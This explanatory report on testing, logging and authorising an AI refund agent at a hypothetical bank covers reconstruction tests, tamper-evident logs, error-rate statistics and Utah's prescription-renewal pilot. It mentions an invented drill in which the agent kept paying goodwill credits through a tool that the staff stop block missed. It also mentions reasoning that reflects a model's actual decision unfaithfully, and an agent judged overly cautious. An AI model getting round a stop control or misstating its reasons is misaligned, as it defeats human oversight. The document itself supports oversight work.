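The bank should sample payments from the ledger, because a sample drawn from the traces would miss any payment without a trace. Refused claims leave no ledger entry, so the bank has to sample those from incoming requests. It should also include reversals, cases that staff approved and cases from before the last model update. In a few cases, the testers should remove an entry from a copy of the trace. If the correct answer then is "the record doesn't show this", a reader who still gives a full account is guessing.

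Suppose two readers work separately on each of 60 cases. Both answer everything correctly and on time in 48 cases, only one does in seven, and neither does in five. If the bank counts a case as reconstructed only when both readers succeed, 80% of the cases count. The bank should also record how long the readers take, because a median doesn't show how many cases are close to the time limit. If the median is six minutes but one case in ten takes more than 14, a slightly longer trace will push those slower cases over the limit.

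Comparing the two readers' answers helps to locate the problem. If they disagree, the record is probably ambiguous. If they give the same wrong answer, it is probably misleading. Some agreement is luck, however, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the readers agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose both readers name the head of refunds as responsible in 90% of cases and another manager in the rest. Chance alone would make them agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. If they actually agree in 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. That is only halfway from chance to perfect agreement, although 91% looks excellent.

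### How well people and tools read traces

Published studies give a bank little reason to assume its staff will pass. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants used an agent's existing step-by-step log to supervise it. Excluding runs that hit technical errors or ran out of time, the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices.

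The researchers then designed a screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. With 12 participants these estimates are rough, but the combination is worrying for anyone designing a complaints screen. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. A neat account of refund R1048 could mislead staff in the same way unless it shows the two fee dates prominently.

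Staff may find diagrams easier to follow than logs. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a tool that shows a coding agent's steps as an interactive diagram, and report that people understood runs and diagnosed errors better with it than with conventional logs. Before building it, they interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents, who doubted agents' summaries of their own work and preferred evidence of actions they could observe. Most of those users were software engineers, so a complaints team may need a simpler view. Reviewers also have limited time. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes interviews in which 17 developers relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review.

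Software can help staff find the critical step in a failed run. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) annotated 170 failed runs by hand, marking the critical step in each. Their tool works out the conditions a correct run should meet, checks every step against them, and gives the violations to a model that picks the critical step. Its accuracy in locating that step was on average 75% higher, in relative terms, than that of earlier methods. If an earlier method found one critical step in five, a gain of that size would mean finding about one in three.

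Long traces are harder for tools too. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) found that earlier methods became much worse at locating errors as traces grew, or failed outright, while a method that judged each step separately did not get worse. A bank could use a tool that works the second way to choose which traces staff should read first. The bank shouldn't count the tool's success as a pass in the reconstruction test, because a person still has to explain the case to the customer.

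### Why a stated reason is not proof

A model's explanation of its own decision is generated text, so it can sound right without describing what produced the decision. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that in some scenarios the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, appeared to reflect its actual reasoning less faithfully than a previous-generation model's did. It also reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of tests for this kind of faithfulness.

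The bank can largely avoid the problem for refunds. An auditor can rerun the policy layer's check in line 6 to confirm why the bank allowed the payment, even if it remains uncertain why the model requested it.

Applicants who are refused credit want to know the reason for the decision. In the United States, Regulation B entitles them to the specific principal reasons. These must describe factors the lender actually considered, and "you did not meet our internal standards" is not enough. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that fluent text can make a groundless reason more persuasive than the correct one. Asking a language model afterwards why it refused the loan is therefore a poor way to comply.

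A lender can test a stated reason for refusing credit by changing the factor it names. Han did this with a simple statistical credit model that had refused an applicant, changing one factor at a time in three tests. Each change moved the score out of the refusal range, as the stated reasons predicted. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a similar standard for language models, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs. Its results suggest that models' explanations often do this, but the explanation given to a particular applicant who complains can still be wrong.

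### Replaying an old decision

Whether Han's "Verifiability Gap" opens depends partly on how much verification the bank can still provide. Han divides this capacity into explainability, a faithful link from the action back to what drove it, and reproducibility, the ability to rebuild the process later. Han writes explainability as

*E* = ω × φ,

where ω is the share of the important steps that the records cover and φ is how faithfully those records reflect what drove the decision. Both run from 0 to 1. If φ is zero, *E* is zero however many logs the bank keeps.

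Han also derives a minimum for how much a record must hold. Let *Y* be the final action, *T* the process that led to it and *B* the record. With *H* measuring uncertainty in bits, an auditor can reconstruct the process only if

*H*(*B*) ≥ *H*(*T* | *Y*).

If the ledger shows a £35 refund that four equally likely processes could have produced, the record needs at least two bits to identify the right one. Han points out that meeting this minimum isn't enough, because the formula counts all stored bits, including those unrelated to the decision. A bank could keep gigabytes of screenshots and still be unable to tell which process produced the refund.

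Reproducibility is harder to ensure because it depends partly on the supplier. Han ran 32 constructed financial cases on four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days. The second release's most common decision matched the first release's in all 32 cases, but the third and fourth releases each matched it in only 29. Anthropic's newer model also did not support a setting that had let users reduce random variation.

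The problem can also occur without a language model. When Han updated the statistical credit model with more data, its overall accuracy was almost identical, but 23 of 1,937 decisions changed. The saved old version reproduced the original decisions exactly. Han therefore wants institutions to keep "executable evidence bundles", which include the model, its settings, the replies from tools and the decision thresholds. If a supplier won't allow that, the institution can run a model on its own machines or give the agent less authority.

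Preserving an entire model seems excessive for a £35 refund when the recorded data and rules already show why the bank paid. The case for preserving it is much stronger for a refused mortgage. However, a successful replay can be misleading. In one of Han's experiments, a small model reproduced its complete record perfectly for 32 real credit applications because it approved all of them, including 12 that the statistical model had refused.

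### Altered and missing entries

A trace is weak evidence if the team that runs the agent can edit it. With append-only storage, software can add entries but nobody can change or delete them during the retention period. Linked hashes make tampering visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data, and each entry's hash also covers the one before:

*h*ₙ = Hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ),

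where *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry. If someone changes £35 to £53 in line 5, the hashes from line 5 onwards no longer match.

Someone who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate all the hashes, or delete the last few entries. A separate team therefore needs to keep a copy of the latest hash, updated for example every 15 minutes, in a system that the agent's developers can't reach. Even then, the hashes show only that nobody has altered the entries since the software wrote them, so an entry that was false when written would still pass the check.

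Numbering events consecutively reveals a gap in the middle of a trace, but not a trace that never started. The policy layer should therefore save each refund call before forwarding it to the ledger, and hold the payment if it can't save the call. The bank can test this by disconnecting the log storage and requesting a £20 refund, which should not go through. Because a storage fault will now stop refunds, staff also need to practise the fallback for that. The bank should compare the policy layer's records with the ledger every day to find refunds without a trace and allowed calls without a result.

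Tallam proposes audit records that let an investigator establish limits on what the system did, even when some evidence is missing. If the bank lost line 5 of the invented trace, line 6 would still show that the policy layer had approved only £35.

### Several agents and uncooperative suppliers

Suppose the bank splits the work so that one agent reads the fees and another pays refunds. The first passes on "two £35 fees in July" and drops the dates. If the second then pays a wrong refund, its trace will look correct because it never received the dates that would have exposed the mistake. The bank has to record what each agent received and passed on, under the same case number. If each case involves five handovers, and each handover has a 98% chance of being recorded, independently of the others, only about 90% of cases will have a complete trace.

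The trace should also record how the bank arranged the agents. Han compared a single agent with a chain of ten agents built on the same model, with random variation switched off. Each arrangement was consistent with itself, but the two reached the same decision in only 16 of 32 cases.

Responsibility can be hard to trace when a task passes through several components. Tallam notes that existing permission software typically records only the most recent caller, so a record might show that the paying agent requested a refund but not who had delegated the task. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) describes outcomes that no single component explains and no single owner can answer for. In its constructed lending example, every component treats applicants with the same cautious score alike, but sparse data lowers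 the scores of people with short credit histories. Lenders therefore approve fewer of them than of equally creditworthy people with longer histories, even though each trace would show every check passing. The bank therefore needs one named owner who is responsible for the whole workflow and also looks at patterns across cases.

Suppliers may withhold part of the record. Davies and Bearman accept that developers have legitimate reasons to keep a model's raw reasoning private, since competitors could train on it and it may contain dangerous information. They recommend access for qualified outsiders such as evaluators, governments and accredited researchers, a group that is unlikely to include a bank that only buys the service.

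The bank can still save everything it sends to the supplier and everything it gets back. Its contract should require a version number with each reply, notice of changes, and access to the supplier's logs for as long as the bank may have to answer for the action. These terms matter most when the supplier runs the whole agent, because the prompts and tool calls may then exist only on the supplier's machines. If staff can't pass the reconstruction test without data that the supplier refuses to provide, the agent should keep drafting and leave the payments to people.

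### What the law requires organisations to keep

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, so they don't cover the refund agent.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | A system that can automatically log events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring its operation | The system's lifetime |
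| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers | Keep the automatic logs under their control | A period suited to the purpose, at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers | Keep the automatic logs under their control | The same |
| UK Money Laundering Regulations 2017, regulation 40 | Banks and other covered firms | Keep enough supporting records to reconstruct a customer's transactions | Generally until five years after the relationship ends, with a ten-year limit for individual transactions |
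| US Regulation B | Lenders | Keep applications and the information used to assess them | Generally 25 months after telling a consumer the decision |

Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

The money-laundering rule applies to the invented bank, but it is meant to trace money. A record of the accounts, the amount and the date could satisfy it without showing which version of the agent requested the refund or which rule allowed it. The bank needs those details for its own reconstruction test, whether or not a statute requires them.

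### Keeping less personal data

Data protection law in Britain and the EU also limits what the bank may keep. Under the principle of data minimisation, an organisation should hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose. It also shouldn't keep that data in identifiable form for longer than necessary. A full trace can easily breach both limits. The bank may need a bereaved customer's message to settle her £35 claim, but it will struggle to justify keeping the message for ten years.

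One compromise is to keep different parts of the trace for different periods. The bank might keep the amounts, versions, rules and approvals for as long as the law requires, but delete the customer's message after a year unless she has complained. It could also replace names with codes, store the key to those codes separately, and let complaints handlers open only the cases assigned to them.

To be able to delete messages, the bank can keep them outside the append-only log, which nobody can edit, and put only their hashes in the chain. Deleting a message then doesn't break the links. A short message such as "yes" would be easy to guess from its hash, so the software should add a random value to the message before hashing it and delete that value along with the message.

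Once the bank deletes a customer's messages, nobody can check whether the agent misread them, and a summary written by the agent is no substitute. The bank can find out how much evidence it has lost by repeating the reconstruction test on cases past the deletion date. If staff still answer all three questions correctly, the bank didn't need the deleted text for that purpose. If they fail mainly on refused claims, where the customer's words are often the only evidence of what she asked for, the bank has a specific reason to keep those messages longer.

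## How many test cases are enough

Before the bank lets the agent pay refunds, it needs to estimate how many will be wrong. Suppose it tests the agent on 250 claims and finds no errors. The agent could still get 1% of claims wrong, because an agent with that error rate would handle 250 claims without a mistake about 8% of the time.

### From simulated customers to real payments

Testers who write simulated cases know the right answers and can include rare situations, such as a claim from a woman acting for a father with dementia. They can also add cases that should be escalated and cases that test the limits. But they can only write about problems they have thought of, and their invented customers tend to explain themselves too clearly. If a language model plays the customer, it may misread the bank's fee rules in the same way as the agent.

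In a replay, the bank gives the agent past claims, with the account data as it stood at the time. The customer messages are real, including their typos. However, a replay can't follow a conversation in a new direction. If the agent asks for a date that the original clerk didn't ask for, it gets no reply. The old file may also reveal the right answer, for example in a note about the complaint that followed. And last year's claims don't cover an account that the bank launched last month.

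In shadow running, the agent decides today's cases, but the policy layer records each refund call instead of forwarding it to the ledger. Staff decide the same cases without seeing the agent's answers. This shows how the agent handles new fees, but not what happens once it pays refunds. No refund call times out, because none reaches the ledger, and fraudsters have no reason to target an agent that can't send them money.

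When the agent acts with staff approval, its calls reach the ledger, so the bank sees timeouts and rejected accounts. But staff still review its actions before they take effect, so fraudsters who would exploit an unsupervised agent may stay away. Staff also tend to accept a proposal they see before deciding for themselves, so the approval rate probably overstates the agent's accuracy.

The more realistic methods can't replace simulation, because rare cases may not turn up in months of real claims.

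### The rule of three

Let *p* be the agent's true error rate. If the cases are independent, the chance of finding no errors in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bank wants to rule out any error rate that would give such a clean result less than 5% of the time, so it solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

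*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an agent makes no errors in a test, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about three divided by the number of test cases. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 250 error-free cases, the limit is 1.2%. A bank needs about 600 error-free cases to lower it to 0.5%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. Each error in the test raises the limit.

| Errors found in *n* cases | 95% upper limit | Cases needed for a limit of 0.5% |
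|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 600 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 950 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 1,260 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 1,550 |

An agent that makes two errors in 1,000 cases has an observed error rate of 0.2%, but its true rate could be as high as 0.63%.

The bank should count only the cases the agent would settle alone. If the triggers escalate 5% of the 1,700 small requests, 1,615 automatic refunds remain each day. At an error rate of 0.5%, about eight of those would be wrong. In the earlier illustration, 34 of the 1,700 drafts were wrong and the triggers caught 20. The other 14 amount to 0.87% of the automatic refunds. An agent with that error rate would have an 11% chance of passing a test of 250 cases without an error, but only about a 0.5% chance with 600 cases.

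A zero-error test also fails good agents. One with a true error rate of 0.1% has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 600 cases. The bank could test 1,260 cases and accept up to two errors, which gives the same 0.5% limit and would pass the good agent 87% of the time. But it has to choose between these tests before starting. If it plans for 600 cases, finds one error and extends the test to 950, an agent with an error rate of 0.5% has about a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

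### Where the arithmetic breaks down

An agent's errors tend to come in groups, because if it misreads one fee, it gets every claim about that fee wrong. Suppose the bank tests 600 claims about 60 fees, ten for each. If the agent is always right or always wrong about a given fee, nine of every ten claims add nothing, and 600 clean cases are worth only 60. The upper limit is then about 5%. When results within a group are only partly alike, a common approximation for the effective number of cases is

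*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *q*),

where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *q* runs from 0, if their results are unrelated, to 1, if they are always the same. With ten cases per fee and a *q* of 0.3, 600 cases are worth about 162, and the limit is 1.9%. At its average of 170 small requests an hour during the ten-hour day, the refund bank receives 600 in about three and a half hours, but it would learn much more from 600 that it had spread over several weeks.

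A random sample may also contain no dangerous cases. If one claim in 1,000 comes from a customer whose abusive partner can see her account, a random sample of 600 claims has a 55% chance of including none of these. The bank has to add such cases deliberately and report their results separately, because mixing them in would distort the overall error rate.

Small groups of customers pose a similar problem. If 2% of the bank's customers write in Welsh, a random sample of 600 includes about 12 of their claims. Even if the agent gets all 12 right, its error rate for those customers could be as high as 22%. To establish a limit of 0.5% for them as well, the bank needs about 600 claims in Welsh.

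The bank also needs a reliable answer key, and staff decisions may not provide one. If staff decide 2% of claims wrongly, a perfect agent will disagree with them about 12 times in 600 and appear to fail. Errors are harder to notice when staff and the agent misread the same fee, because their answers agree and the bank marks the case correct. Two people should therefore decide each case independently, with a third to settle differences, and someone should recheck a sample of the cases where everyone agreed.

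At six minutes per decision, two people who each decide 3,000 cases would need 600 hours in total, compared with 120 hours for 600 cases. The extra work still seems worthwhile for the refund agent. A limit of 0.5% allows eight wrong refunds a day, which would cost £280, or about £102,000 a year if the agent paid out every day.

A new model version also makes the old results out of date. The bank can still rerun the old cases to check whether anything has got worse. But if the agent fails three of 600 cases and passes all 600 after a repair, the bank has learned mainly that its developers fixed those three. It needs cases that the developers haven't seen.

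### Serious errors and human errors

In a plain error rate, a £5 overpayment counts the same as a refusal that leaves a customer without rent money. Suppose that in 1,000 cases, one version of the agent makes six £5 overpayments, while another refuses two valid claims and pushes both customers into debt. The second has the lower error rate, 0.2% compared with 0.6%. If the bank weights each small overpayment at 1 and each of these refusals at 10, the first version looks better, with a weighted total of 6 compared with 20.

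The weights are a matter of judgement, and a weighted average still lets good results on easy claims offset serious harm elsewhere. The bank should therefore set a separate pass mark for severe errors, such as none in 600 cases that testers chose because a mistake would be serious.

The bank could also compare the agent with its staff. If staff get 1% of refunds wrong, a bank that insists on 0.1% from the agent may reject an agent that makes fewer errors than they do. In a fair comparison, both decide the same claims, and experts judge the answers without knowing whose they are. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 1% and 0.5%, at the usual 5% significance level, the bank would need roughly 4,700 decisions from each.

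An agent with the same error rate as staff can also do more harm, because it can repeat one mistake across far more customers than a single clerk could. Matching the staff error rate seems a reasonable minimum for small overpayments that the bank can absorb, but it isn't enough for errors that could spread quickly or do lasting damage.

### Running the same case again

An agent built on a language model may decide the same claim differently on a second attempt. τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark released in 2024, measures this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at a task. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is

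C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The benchmark then averages the estimates across tasks. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a success rate of 75%, but its pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%.

When the benchmark came out, GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Those figures are out of date, but recent models can still be inconsistent, as Claude Sonnet 5 was in Yan's labelling test and GPT-5.6 Luna was in *RetryBench*.

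Agents with the same average success rate can fail in different ways. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting any given claim right on each run, its pass^8, the chance of getting the same claim right eight times in a row, is only 43%. Another agent may always succeed on nine claims in ten and always fail on the tenth, which gives the same average but a pass^8 of 90%. The second agent is easier to repair because testers can reproduce its mistakes.

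With the policy only in the prompt, the airline agent in the ToolGuard experiment was closer to the second pattern. It passed five of the 22 tasks ten times in a row. With the same 45% chance of success on every task, it would almost certainly not have done that on any of them.

Repeated runs don't count as new cases, however. If the bank runs 60 claims ten times each, it has still tested the agent on only 60 customers' claims. The refund bank could run 100 of its claims eight times each to find the kinds of claim that the agent decides inconsistently, and send those to staff.

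### Utah's first 250 prescriptions

Utah is testing an AI agent that renews residents' prescriptions, a task where mistakes can injure people. The agent, run by the health technology company Doctronic, checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the label and a prescription database, and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

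Accounts differ on how many renewals physicians had to check first. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports 250 prescriptions in each medication class. Under the terms both sides signed in October 2025, physicians had to check renewals for the first 250 patients overall, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Physicians would then check renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they were issued, and 5–10% of all renewals each month from then on. The agreement lists benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the agent, but gives no figures for them.

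The office has since changed the terms. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the pilot could previously advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each medication group now needs 250 of its own, and the office must approve the move. This is a large improvement because the approved list has about 190 drugs, so the old total would average little more than one prescription per drug.

Even 250 cases per group without an error would be consistent with an error rate as high as 1.2%. If a dangerous drug interaction occurs in one renewal in 1,000, 250 renewals have a 78% chance of including none. The cases also aren't independent. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that many patients come back for a second or third prescription, so the agent may rely on the same misunderstood medical history several times.

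The results for the first five months, which the state released in May, fell far short of 250 clean cases. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the first physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed that request. The agreement rate rises to 97% if a case counts as a success when either physician agreed with the agent. But because second physicians reviewed only disagreements, they could raise the agreement rate but could not catch a bad renewal that the first physician had approved.

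The physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. They judged whether each renewal was appropriate from the information the agent had gathered. If the agent didn't ask about a symptom, the physician might never have learned of it, and the two would have agreed. In Doctronic's own earlier study, which the agreement cites, its system's treatment plans aligned with clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. That study tested a different task, so the figure was a poor guide to how often physicians would accept a renewal without asking for more information.

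Physicians considered the agent overly cautious in 31% of the cases it sent to them instead of approving. Doctronic's co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients who need their medicine, but the earlier reviews would then describe a more cautious agent than the one in use. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state's AI office called the overcaution welcome in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it.

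About three months into the pilot, the office wrote in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Physicians still had to authorise every renewal at that point, so the good record reflects the work of both the agent and its reviewers. The office also noted there that outside testers had found weaknesses someone could deliberately exploit.

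Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April, and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every refill. These reviews protect patients for now, but they don't settle how much evidence the state should require before ending them.

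Part of the dispute is about which human standard to use. The board argued that a renewal calls for a fresh clinical assessment. Doctronic claimed in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without clinical interaction. In May the AI office considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records, and its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed the benefits against the information that American prescribers routinely have. It makes sense to compare an agent with ordinary practice when judging whether patients are worse off than before, but if ordinary practice is careless, an agent that matches it will be too.

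TechTarget also reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher, warns about "scope creep", where vendors make large changes to a tool after its adoption without the same scrutiny. The 250-per-group rule would limit this if the office restarted the count after each significant change to the agent.

Utah's newer pilots in which an AI diagnoses and treats a few specific conditions have firmer pass marks. Two physicians must independently approve every prescription at first, and a pilot can apply for lighter review only with at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" over hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a finding that must halt the agent, such as pregnancy in the acne pilot. The strength of this test depends on how many patients had a hard stop. If only 20 patients in 400 did, and the agent caught all 20, it could still miss up to 14% of hard stops in future. FOX 13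 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state has also brought in outside evaluators for clinical pilots.

### Tying the result to one deployment

A test result applies only to the agent and conditions that produced it. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard way to record those conditions. The paper is a working draft from September, and its lead author, Mike Hsu, used to run the OCC. Each Profile covers one agent as one institution has set it up, and claims that it works reliably within a boundary, which they write as

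*S* = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*).

*T* is the autonomy tier, from T0 (the agent can only suggest actions) to T4 (the agent acts without approval at the time of the action). *O* is the operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the setting in which a system is meant to work. *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and *C* is the set of controls around the agent. The table applies the scheme to the refund bank.

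| Part of the claim | Drafting refunds | Paying refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | T0: a person carries out the task | T3: the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure |
| Domain | Fee disputes from British retail customers | The same |
| Permitted actions | Read accounts, draft, recommend | These, and move funds |
| Prohibited actions | Move funds, change access rights | Change access rights, create other agents |
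| Controls | No access to the payment tool | The £100 ceiling, the caps, escalation and the stop button |

Each entry in a Profile points to a test the agent can fail. For example, the claim about the domain is false if the agent carries on when a customer starts asking about a mortgage. A Profile also sets floors, which are conditions the agent must meet however well it does on average, and lists the changes that cancel the claim. These normally include adding a more consequential class of action or switching to a new model that could behave differently. The bank therefore couldn't use a Profile of its drafting agent to justify letting the agent make payments.

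Hsu and colleagues distinguish three levels of assurance. At Level 1 the bank describes its agent from documents and settings, at Level 2 it runs its own tests, and at Level 3 an independent assessor runs the tests. The tier, domain, actions and controls can each have a different level, and the headline level is the lowest of the four. If an assessor has verified everything except the controls, which the bank has only described, the agent has a Level 1 Profile.

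The scheme makes it harder to pass off a vendor's benchmark score as evidence about a bank's own agent. But the levels describe who tested the agent and how, while each test plan sets its own number of runs and minimum results. Two banks could both reach Level 2, one with 60 cases and the other with 3,000. A supervisor who reads "Level 2" on the refund agent's Profile should therefore check the number of claims, the dates they cover, the errors in each customer group and who decided the right answers.

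## Making, staging and withdrawing the decision

Once the hypothetical bank has its test results, it has to decide whether the agent may pay refunds, on what terms and for how long. At the same time, it should decide what would lead it to withdraw that permission.

### The decision file

The people who decide need one short document, here called the decision file. The refund bank's file starts with the exact permission that the refunds team wants:

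> From 1 March, agent 4.3 (model M-9, prompt 34, rules version 19) may refund disputed account fees to British retail customers. In the final stage, it may pay without approval up to £100 per refund, £100 per customer in any 30 days, and £7,500 in total in any 60 minutes. If it refuses a claim, it must offer the customer a review by staff. The permission ends on 31 August.

Each limit in this request matches a rule in the policy layer, so someone outside the team can compare the two line by line. A request to "automate small refunds" would leave an engineer guessing what the signatories had agreed to.

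The file then gives the test results and lists the open faults, with what the bank is doing about each. For example, if the agent misreads fees in euros, the policy layer might send every claim that includes them to staff. A file that lists no faults is suspect, because a thousand test claims will usually reveal some odd behaviour even in an agent that passes.

The rest of the file identifies the person accountable for the permission, reproduces an independent reviewer's questions with the team's answers, and gives the expiry date. The bank should also put that date into the policy layer's rules, so that the ceiling drops to zero on 1 September unless someone renews the permission.

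### Who signs

Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC's framework for examiners mentions accountable executives, an owner for each use of AI, and approval authority at important stages. The framework lets the bank choose who fills these roles.

At the refund bank, the head of refunds should sign as owner. According to Mondaq, the FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to own the risks of AI in their areas from the design stage onwards. They must understand enough to oversee and challenge its use, but they don't have to be technical experts. The head of refunds should be able to explain what happens to a £140 claim, even if she can't explain how the model works.

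The risk department should give the second signature, and it needs the power to refuse as well as to comment. This follows the "three lines of defence" model common in banking, which de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues apply to agents. The business runs the agent and is accountable for its results, a separate risk function sets policy and challenges the figures, and internal audit checks both. Internal audit shouldn't sign the decision, since it may later have to criticise how the bank made it.

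The team that built the agent should write much of the file, because it knows the faults best. But it has chosen which failures to repair, may have a launch date to meet, and can't easily spot a type of claim it never thought of. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a proposal for giving agents autonomy one skill at a time, bars agents from promoting themselves and requires a recorded human authorisation. It makes sense to be equally cautious about letting people authorise a promotion that their work depends on.

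An independent reviewer who reads only the builders' summary adds little. The risk department should choose some of the test claims itself and run the stop test with its own staff. A small firm without a risk department could ask a director from another part of the business to do this, or pay an outsider.

### The refund bank's results

The bank set the pass marks below before it ran the tests. All the figures are invented.

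| Row | Measure | Pass mark | Result | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Payments above any limit, in 2,000 tool calls sent with the agent's credentials | 0 | 0 | The agent keeps drafting |
| Escalation | Messages from vulnerable customers that the agent fails to escalate, out of 60 | At most 6 | 4 | Staff approve every refund |
| Rollback | Share of the money recovered from 100 wrong refunds | 70% | 60% | A lower hourly cap |
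| Drills | Payments to customers after staff press stop, in three drills | 0 | 3 | The agent keeps drafting |
| Records | Cases that two readers both explain correctly, out of 60 | At least 54 | 48 | A £25 ceiling |
| Test cases | Wrong decisions in 1,260 claims that the agent would settle alone | At most 2 | 1 | Staff approve every refund |

The agent fails three rows. In one drill, staff blocked refunds, but the agent instead issued three goodwill credits through a tool the block didn't cover. It therefore stays limited to drafting until engineers extend the block and a new drill succeeds.

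The other two failures allow a smaller change. At the 70% pass mark, a burst of wrong refunds that used up the £7,500 cap would cost the bank £2,250. At 60%, the bank can keep the loss at £2,250 by cutting the cap to £5,625. That cap is less than the £5,950 the agent would pay out in an average hour under a £100 ceiling, but it is ample under a £25 ceiling. The £25 ceiling also reduces the amount at risk in the cases that staff can't yet explain.

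A lower ceiling only helps if the policy layer enforces it and staff can stop the agent, so a failure in either control should block the change outright. A lower ceiling also wouldn't fix poor escalation, because a widow owed £15 may need help as much as one owed £95. If the agent had failed on test cases, the bank might still have let it pay small claims on its own, but only after new tests showed that its errors were confined to larger claims.

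### Why good scores can't offset a failed stop test

Suppose the bank scored each row out of 100 and took the average. Limits and test cases would each score about 100, escalation 93, records 80, rollback 60 and the failed stop test 0. The average would be about 72, so a pass mark of 70 would let the agent start making payments to customers even though staff couldn't reliably stop it.

The earlier formula for the bank's loss includes the cap, the time until the agent stops and the share of the money recovered, but not the error rate from the tests. An agent that got one claim in 1,260 wrong in testing can still get every claim wrong once the fee system starts recording fees twice. If nobody can stop it for ten hours, it could pay out £75,000, and the bank would lose £30,000 after recovering 60%.

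A more accurate agent will need stopping less often, but the tests measure accuracy under conditions the bank knew about and are little help in predicting how often those conditions will change. The repair also takes little work here, since engineers only have to add one tool to a block.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues similarly argue that risk ratings should show access to payments, effects on regulated customers and irreversible actions as separate items, and that low values on other items shouldn't offset them.

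### From approval to £100

Once the repaired stop control passes a new drill, the bank can begin a staged release. Suppose 600 of the day's 1,700 smaller claims are for £25 or less and average £15.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Hourly cap on unapproved refunds | Minimum before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay refunds up to £100 once staff approve each one | None allowed | 30 days, and 1,260 rechecked claims with at most 2 errors |
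| 2 | Pay up to £25 alone, and the rest once staff approve | £1,500 | 60 days, and the same test for claims up to £25 and, separately, from £25.01 to £100 |
| 3 | Pay up to £100 alone | £5,625, or £7,500 once recovery reaches 70% | Renewal by 31 August |

Each stage's minimum period is long enough to include a month-end, when many fees fall due. If staff independently recheck 50 claims a day, they need 26 days to reach 1,260 in stage 1 and 51 days to cover both groups in stage 2.

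The bank has to test the larger claims separately in stage 2, because success with £15 refunds is weak evidence of how the agent will handle £90 ones. Fraudsters may ignore an agent that pays £25 but target it once it pays £100. The bank should therefore watch the first weeks of stage 3 most closely, even if the earlier stages went perfectly.

Other proposals combine a minimum period with a performance standard. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, has four tiers. It recommends at least three working cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third, with no critical errors in the evaluation period. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes agents that repair computer networks, and requires them to stay above a threshold on every metric for a minimum period. One of its metrics is how often people override the agent.

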